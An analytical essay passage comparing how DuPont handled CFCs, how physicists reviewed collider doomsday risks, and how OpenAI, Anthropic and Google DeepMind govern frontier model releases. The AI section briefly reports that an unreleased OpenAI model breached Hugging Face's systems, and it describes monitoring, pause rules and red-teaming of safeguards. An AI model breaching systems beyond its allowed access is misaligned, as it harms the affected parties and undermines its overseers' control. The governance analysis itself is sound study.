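In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was falling drastically each spring. The Nimbus 7 satellite had also recorded the loss, but its data-processing software had thrown out the low readings. The standard models had predicted slow thinning and no hole because they left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in cold polar clouds. In those reactions, the compound chlorine nitrate helps release chlorine in a form that destroys ozone. In 1976 Ward had cited chlorine nitrate as a reason to expect less damage. The designers of Castle Bravo had made a similar mistake about lithium-7.

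At first nobody could show that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the wider question of how CFCs affect ozone, using models much like the standard ones. They found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise.

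In a statement that September, DuPont still saw no immediate hazard and pointed out that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. But it now thought that settling the scientific questions, which it had once expected to take three years, "could take decades". After 11 years of treating uncertainty as a reason to wait, DuPont concluded that it would be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions" because nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It estimated that substitutes would take about five years to bring to market if someone provided the incentive.

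DuPont also called for an international treaty. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production by about the end of the century.

### Twenty days in March 1988

Soon after the signing, scientists published aircraft measurements of chlorine monoxide (ClO) over Antarctica, which were strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone there. On 22 February 1988 three US senators challenged DuPont to keep its promise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, Heckert repeated the promise in his reply on 4 March but added that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

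Fairly little of DuPont's income was at stake. It had 50 per cent of the American CFC market and 27 per cent of the world market in 1985, but its CFC sales of about $600 million a year were only 2 per cent of its total sales.

On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed immediately advised the head of DuPont's CFC division to cut production, and on 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. It set no date, but it hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years, the same lead time it had given in 1986.

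The panel had measured a loss of ozone, not an increase in skin cancer, so DuPont could have insisted that nobody had yet shown a health hazard. DuPont had worded its promise vaguely enough that it could wait almost 13 years and then act without proof of injury.

DuPont made its announcement before the head of the EPA, its regulator, called for a complete phase-out in September. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995. DuPont was still making CFCs for sale in 1995, 20 years after the advertisement. It said that the US government had asked it to continue, and that it had cut production for sale by 75 per cent since 1986.

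### Science, regulation or profit?

DuPont has always maintained that it followed the science. The timing of its reversal in March 1988 supports this, because Heckert had refused to stop making CFCs only 20 days earlier and the panel's report was the one large change in between. Science explains the company's actions in 1986 less well, because nobody had yet measured a global loss of ozone, and DuPont had not changed its position when the Academy predicted a loss of 16 per cent.

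The threat of regulation fits the timing in 1986 better. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on CFCs. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts that the settlement required the agency to make a decision on domestic production by 1986. DuPont had already seen American producers lose an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the US aerosol ban, while European companies continued to sell CFCs for spray cans. A treaty would restrict DuPont's rivals as well.

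Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. The main CFCs were cheap commodities that earned little. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. No customer would pay that price while ordinary CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. They think the 1988 announcement sped up a decision the company had in effect made in 1986. Smith dates the expiry of DuPont's patents to the 1940s, which rules out the cruder explanation that the company wanted a ban because its patents were running out.

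DuPont's research budget is some evidence against the profit explanation. The company revived its work on substitutes in 1986, but by Smith's account it spent less than half its usual share of sales on that research until 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. A company planning to capture a new market would probably have spent more earlier. The market also turned out smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, and Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. In 1986 DuPont may still have expected to do well, but it looks more like a company preparing for rules it thought it could not avoid.

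In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke disputes the usual story in which science became certain, governments regulated and industry then invented substitutes. The American rules support him, because Congress first dealt with uses that already had substitutes. DuPont similarly agreed to a limit when it believed it could replace CFCs in about five years, and the panel's findings then persuaded it to go further.

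The promise had less influence than any of these. DuPont had left the condition vague and was the one to judge whether it had been met, and it made money for as long as it decided the condition was unmet. In 1992 it wrote that giving up CFCs would have "no meaningful impact on our financial results". If 2 per cent of sales was enough to make DuPont this slow, a company that had made such a promise about its main product would have a much stronger reason to keep finding the evidence inadequate.

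Still, the promise was public, and the senators could hold the company to it many years later. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that people generally saw the senators' letter as an embarrassment for DuPont, which was proud of its environmental reputation. DuPont denied that the letter had affected its decision. The panel's report was harder to dismiss, because the panel did not answer to DuPont and one of the company's own scientists had served on it.

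Smith argues that DuPont should have published objective standards of proof in advance and stopped production once the evidence met them. This would have removed much of the company's discretion, but the standard would have had to refer to predicted ozone losses rather than measured ones. If DuPont had promised to stop when scientists measured a loss of 2 per cent, it could have kept its promise in 1988 and the ozone layer would still have kept thinning for years.

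## Particle colliders and reviews by a laboratory's own experts

Ozone loss was gradual, so DuPont could wait for someone to measure it. Physicists had to determine in advance whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, because nobody would survive such an accident to study it. The question became public in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter about black holes from Walter Wagner, who had trained as a nuclear physicist. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei at record energies.

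The theorist Frank Wilczek wrote a reply for the magazine to calm one fear but seems to have started another, which Johnson (2009) finds ironic in *The Black Hole Case*. Wilczek mentioned a hypothetical object called a strangelet, and although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", reporters wanted to know more.

### The feared outcomes

Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, and some theorists think such matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how it might sink to the Earth's centre and convert the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet, which is more likely in theory, would collect electrons as any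 nucleus does and cause no harm.

Vacuum decay would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might push a tiny region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Under Einstein's theory of gravity, no collider could make a black hole. But if space has extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at very short distances, and a collider might then make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. A black hole that did not evaporate might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume the planet.

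### Who chose the reviewers

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, responded to the press reports by asking four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the dangers. They came from other institutions, but he chose them. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions for a strangelet disaster: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, the lumps would have to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The panel thought each of these unlikely and saw no reason to delay the collider.

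Dar and his co-authors, who worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, reached the same conclusion. CERN was a rival and, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes, could have gained from a delay at Brookhaven, which makes its physicists' agreement more persuasive. But CERN was planning similar collisions at its own Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and a general fear of colliders would have hurt it too.

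CERN's management commissioned two safety reviews of the LHC. Six physicists, five of them from outside CERN, wrote *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), which found "no basis for any conceivable threat". *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated that work, but four of its five reviewers belonged to CERN's own theory division. Its analysis of black holes relied on a long calculation in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008). Michelangelo Mangano was also one of the five reviewers, so he was partly vouching for his own work.

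The president of the CERN Council, which represents the member governments, then asked for a separate opinion. According to CERN, the request went to a committee of 20 outside scientists, and five of them, including a Nobel laureate, examined the documents in detail. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* fully endorsed the conclusions. This was the best check any of the reviews received, because the request came from the governments' side rather than from the managers. Still, all five were physicists, and the committee's regular job was to advise the Council on CERN's science.

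These groups could advise against starting a collider, but none had the authority to stop one. That decision belonged to the laboratories and the governments that funded them.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays, which are mostly nuclei from space, constantly cause similar collisions when they strike the Earth, some with far more energy than any collider can provide. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electron volts to match an LHC collision. According to Ellis and colleagues, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface measures 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so it receives about 250,000 hits a second, or more than 3 × 10²² over its 4.5 billion years. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over their working lives. Cosmic rays have therefore produced about 100,000 times as many such collisions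 on the Earth as the whole LHC programme, and about a billion times as many on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

The comparison with cosmic rays is weakened by a difference in the speed of what the collisions produce. A cosmic ray hits an atom that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision makes flies on at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on and can leave a new object almost standing still. If a dangerous object would pass through the Earth when fast but stay when slow, the Earth could have survived all those natural collisions and still be at risk from a collider.

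The Brookhaven panel used the Moon as evidence because it has no atmosphere, so heavy cosmic-ray nuclei strike the heavy nuclei in its surface directly. Iron has hit iron there about 10²⁸ times, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned for RHIC. But the panel had to make assumptions, because most of those impacts had less energy than RHIC's, iron is lighter than gold, and a fast strangelet might break up in the lunar rock before it slowed down.

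Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from such collisions would drift in interstellar gas until the gas formed a star, which they would then destroy. Dar and colleagues calculated that if each RHIC collision had a probability p of making a slow, dangerous strangelet, the average new star would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A galaxy of 25 billion stars, each lasting about 10 billion years, would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year. Each loss would look like a supernova, and astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. If strangelets caused no more than half that number, or 0.0025 a year, p would be at most 10⁻¹⁹. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the chance of disaster at RHIC was below one in 500 million a year, or one in 50 million over its planned ten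 years.

Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that even this bound would fail if strangelets decayed after a tiny fraction of a second. Those in space would then disappear long before they reached a star, while one made at RHIC might still have time to start absorbing the nuclei around it.

Most black holes made by a collider would start out electrically charged. The Earth and the Sun would stop even the fast-moving charged black holes that cosmic rays would produce, and both bodies are still here, so charged black holes must be harmless. A neutral black hole would pass through both almost without slowing, so Giddings and Mangano looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop it.

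The result depends on the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have consumed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see and know are over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Neutron stars provide a further but less certain check. Their magnetic fields keep many cosmic rays away, so the calculation needs assumptions about what the rays consist of, or about neutrinos that nobody had yet detected.

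### What survivors can learn from surviving

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified another gap, which affects any argument from the Earth's long survival. Nobody can observe that their own planet was destroyed. Even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the only people able to look at the record would live in regions that had survived, and their record would show no such disaster. This effect is called observer selection.

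The survival of distant stars is better evidence, since people on Earth would still be here to notice if those stars were missing. The Moon's survival is doubtful evidence because Dar and colleagues thought that a planet turning into strange matter might explode like a supernova. If the Moon had done that, there would probably be nobody on Earth to report it.

The survival of distant stars is not evidence against vacuum decay either, because the destruction would reach the Earth together with the light that showed it. The Brookhaven panel had cited an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred close enough to affect the Earth by now, and had put the risk from RHIC below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. That figure depends entirely on the Earth having survived. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common,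 most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years. Natural collisions should cause at least 1,000 times as many disasters as accelerators, so they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the argument contained a "fundamental error". A strangelet cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so a planet that formed late is as likely as one that formed early to survive long enough for observers to appear. He is right about strangelets and black holes. But vacuum decay would ruin a region whether or not its planets had formed, so the argument may still work for the danger for which it was most needed. Kent also objected to the factor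 of 1,000. On the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions it was only 10, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

### How small is small enough?

Kent had been criticising the collider reviews since 2000. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel gave three bounds based on the Moon's survival and wrote that two of them left "a comfortable margin of error". One of those two put the chance of destroying the Earth at no more than about one in 10,000. After Kent objected, the panel removed the phrase, refined its calculation to lower the bounds tenfold, and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the original assurances had by then already helped to win approval for the experiments. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the old version in April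 2003.

Kent later guessed at how the panel had gone wrong. If disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would have had practically no chance of surviving. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made one such strangelet on average, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. By the 95 per cent standard used in the rule of three, the Moon's survival rules out only a chance of disaster above about three in 10,000.

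Kent's main objection was that the bounds allowed too many expected deaths. Dar and colleagues had called their bound of one in 50 million "safe and stringent", but with 6 billion people alive, it allows an expected 120 deaths. The panel's weakest revised bound, one in 100,000, allows an expected 60,000. Kent thought that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone should count as at least equally bad. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

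Kent compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, that standard requires a yearly risk well below 10⁻¹⁵, or below 10⁻²² if future generations count. He acknowledged that the bounds were not estimates of the true risk, which might be zero. But anyone who relies on a bound alone has to be willing to accept a risk as large as that bound.

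Some people involved in policy at the two laboratories had considered a different test, under which a collider would be acceptable if it were less likely than an asteroid to end humanity, or roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everybody dies eventually. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and society to agree on a limit well before anyone built the machine. Reviewers who set the limit after calculating the risk can choose one that the calculation satisfies. He also recommended, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, assigning a second team to attack the case for safety.

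### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe after seeing a report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that do not overlap, and their probabilities add:

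P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. That is the only one of these quantities a safety report can calculate, because no argument can fully allow for its own mistakes.

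Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility of a flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from possible error in the argument, so lowering the report's figure would barely change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same allowance for error, the total would still be one in a million.

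One in 1,000 is a fair estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if all biomedical journals were scrutinised as closely as the best ones. Dar and colleagues' argument took about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the whole argument had about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to bound.

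The collider reviews had already needed correction. RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the observer-selection problem. Advances in string theory also weakened Wilczek's reasons for thinking that no existing accelerator could make black holes. A theory, a model or a calculation can fail independently of the others, and the lithium mistake at Castle Bravo was a failure of the model.

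The remedy is to add a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses, much as Sandia's two strong links respond to different signals. If each argument had one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, the possibility that both were flawed would add only one in a billion to the risk in the example above. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for combining arguments in this way. If black holes do not evaporate, they should also keep their charge, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped them. If they unexpectedly lose their charge, the evidence from white dwarfs rules them out.

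Even so, Ord and colleagues did not think the 2008 report should be the final word on the LHC's safety. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15 per cent, and nobody had offered a reason to believe it was.

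### The physicists' reply

The Brookhaven panel had answered part of this in advance. It wrote that no limit on the risk is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and that the assumptions needed to invalidate the cosmic-ray bounds would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. This is a good reply to the formula, because a mistake in a proof of safety does not create a danger. If the white-dwarf calculation were wrong, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that never evaporate, and some way for them to lose their charge. The chance of disaster given a flaw could therefore be far below one in 1,000.

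Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why their formula gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil. There is no plausible mechanism by which dropping it could end the world, so doing so is no more dangerous than holding on to it. Colliders fall in between, since physicists had described possible mechanisms but thought them very unlikely. The formula does not measure how unlikely they are, but it shows that the answer depends on a judgement about the unknown. CERN left no room for such a judgement when it called the LHC "perfectly safe" just before the first beam in September 2008.

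Opponents also went to court. Physics World reported in 2008 that Wagner and a colleague, Luis Sancho, had sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting. A federal judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a separate request for an emergency halt in August 2008. None of these courts ruled on the physics, so nobody outside the field ever heard both sides and gave a verdict, whereas the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had done so for recombinant DNA.

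### What years of safe running show

RHIC began colliding gold in 2000 and the LHC began colliding protons in 2009. The Earth's survival since then is, on its own, almost worthless as evidence of safety because of observer selection. Even someone who ignored that problem and counted the 26 years since 2000 as 26 trials without a disaster could conclude only that the yearly chance of one was below about 11 per cent. Some of the feared processes would also be slow. In one of Giddings and Mangano's scenarios, a black hole could take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth, so 26 years without apparent harm would not rule it out.

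The collider measurements are much better evidence, because they could have contradicted the safety argument without killing anyone. Ellis and colleagues drew on several years of RHIC data. The particles emerged in the proportions predicted by a model that treats the collision as a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet forming in that heat would be like an ice cube forming in a furnace. RHIC also collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, and the results supported the Brookhaven panel's assumptions about iron striking the Moon. Direct searches found no strangelets. The data also implied that strangelets were less likely at the LHC's higher energies than at RHIC's. The first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for an initial test of the furnace model.

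The CERN Scientific Policy Committee warned that the white-dwarf argument, though it covered the LHC, would need more work before it could cover colliders of much higher energy. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) took up that work for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They ruled out stable black holes that carry an electric charge, which had also been the easier case to rule out at the LHC.

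## The safety structures that frontier AI companies have built

Physicists reviewed the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider three times between 2003 and 2008. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have to judge the safety of new models several times a year. Each model may be able to do things that no earlier one could, so the last model's clean record is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

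All three companies publish rules for making these judgements. Most of the rules are conditional commitments, like DuPont's promise about CFCs but with far more detailed conditions. The company promises that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will add safeguards before going further. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they share features including conditions for halting development, oversight from inside and outside the company, and a procedure for updating the policy.

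### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025 and covers three AI abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI chose them because each could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in a way that was not possible with the tools of 2021. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework.

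A model reaches the first of two thresholds, "High", if it significantly increases an existing danger. It reaches the second, "Critical", if it could create a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent", which is close to a definition of unprecedented risk. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

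Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on the model. They use a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people often find ways to draw out more of them later. If the scores are inconclusive, staff can commission a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by outside specialists.

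The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of senior OpenAI staff, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then ask for more evidence or recommend release, stronger safeguards, or a more limited release. OpenAI wants such recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

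At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could also delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. But the framework does not require the committee's approval in advance, so the committee has to notice a bad decision in time to stop it.

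OpenAI's chief executive can overrule its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the board can overrule the chief executive, but the SAG cannot overrule anyone. The chief executive appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Management can also make decisions without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), William Stevens's safety department at Sandia could only advise, but Sandia's engineers could persuade a member of a military review committee to write a minority opinion. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation and report suspected breaches of the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has no stated rule that a dissent within the SAG must reach the board.

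### OpenAI's promise to halt, and its exception for rivals

OpenAI has to add safeguards to a High model before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On paper, this is real authority to stop development, but OpenAI writes the standard itself, and nobody outside the company has to agree that it is high enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, complained that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

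OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached a Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. In mid-August, the revision was still only a plan. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold.

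OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research shows how hard it is to define a condition for something that has never happened. One test is whether AI has produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and kept up that pace for several months. A company that waited for this result would already have had months of the acceleration it wanted to guard against, much as a CFC maker that waited for a measured loss of ozone would have acted too late. OpenAI therefore also counts an earlier sign, an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists, although people could argue for a long time about whether an agent qualifies.

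The framework also contains an exception for competition. If OpenAI can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) contrasted this exception with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk.

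The exception makes sense for a single release, because withholding an ability that anyone can get elsewhere protects few people. But the exception also ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of a less careful company. If several companies had the same exception, each could lower its safeguards to just above the next company's, and all of them could end up with safeguards close to the weakest.

The 2025 revision also gave less priority to safety drills. OpenAI preferred continuous "red-teaming", in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Red-teaming is a good way to find weak safeguards, but drills also test whether people respond properly once a safeguard has failed, which is why high-reliability organisations rehearse so much.

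### OpenAI's changes since August 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied that the changes were simply a reaction to the breach.

OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, contains the most important change to stop authority. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

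Under this rule, the people who want to continue have to show that doing so is safe, as the Drell panel had wanted for nuclear weapons. The rule also gives the decision to people close to the work, whereas the 2025 framework leaves it with the chief executive. But it only lets the teams pause a particular activity, not block the release of a model.

In September OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a full safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by the company's own staff and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage, and a central system can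 cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stricter precautions than the one below, as did NIH's four levels of containment for recombinant DNA. If Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind, the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

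Anthropic withdrew that promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not weaken any existing safeguard, but turned some future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. One was RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers. Time reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

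Anthropic's main reason for the change was that some of its commitments made sense only if other developers matched them. It thought that if it paused alone, it might fall behind less careful companies, and that this would make the world less safe. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

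An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The essay accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic who replied on the forum LessWrong thought this understated the problem, writing that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

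Anthropic may well be right that a pause by one careful company could leave the frontier to others, and its original policy included a warning that it might change. But competition was already the obvious obstacle to a pause in 2023. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic gave up its promise because pausing had come to mean that. Anthropic stated its condition more clearly than DuPont had, but it had at least as much freedom because it kept the power to change the promise. It withdrew the promise openly, though, so outsiders knew at once that they could no longer rely on it.

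The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safety work and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. It has also set rules for how outside reviewers are chosen, when they start, what they can see, and what their reviews must contain. Anthropic has revised the text repeatedly but kept the same main sections. *Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and *Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July.

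### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also has an unusual body above its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they would eventually have this power over a majority of the board. The company must also notify the trustees before taking certain actions that could significantly change its business.

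The Trust can choose directors who care about safety, and a board with a majority of such directors could replace the chief executive, but the Trust cannot order a training run to stop. Its power is serious but slow, so it is probably better suited to correcting a company that has drifted over several years than to stopping a dangerous decision within a week. The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from management. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent, so the Trust is not fully protected from investors who want the company to move faster.

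### Google DeepMind's review councils

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover abilities such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. The September version added harmful manipulation of people. DeepMind tests its models at intervals and sets an alert threshold below each level, so that it has time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches that level.

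When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind staff draw up a response plan. The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework named three bodies that might review and approve the plan: the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, staff must write a safety case and the appropriate body must accept it before the model is released to the public. In September 2025 the company extended this approach to cover large-scale use within Google of models that could greatly speed up AI research, since such models might be dangerous even if the public never had access to them.

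On paper, these councils have more power than OpenAI's SAG because they approve plans rather than only advise on them. But they are committees of the company that wants to release the model. Google DeepMind also warns that its safeguards may protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection, although it does not attach a formal exception to this warning.

### How the three companies compare

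Senior managers control releases at all three companies, and none lets an outside safety reviewer veto a release. The companies differ mainly in who above management has the authority to stop them. OpenAI has a board committee and Anthropic has the Trust, while Google DeepMind belongs to a much larger corporation and has no equivalent of the Trust. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the clearest case of staff being required to stop work without first asking an executive.

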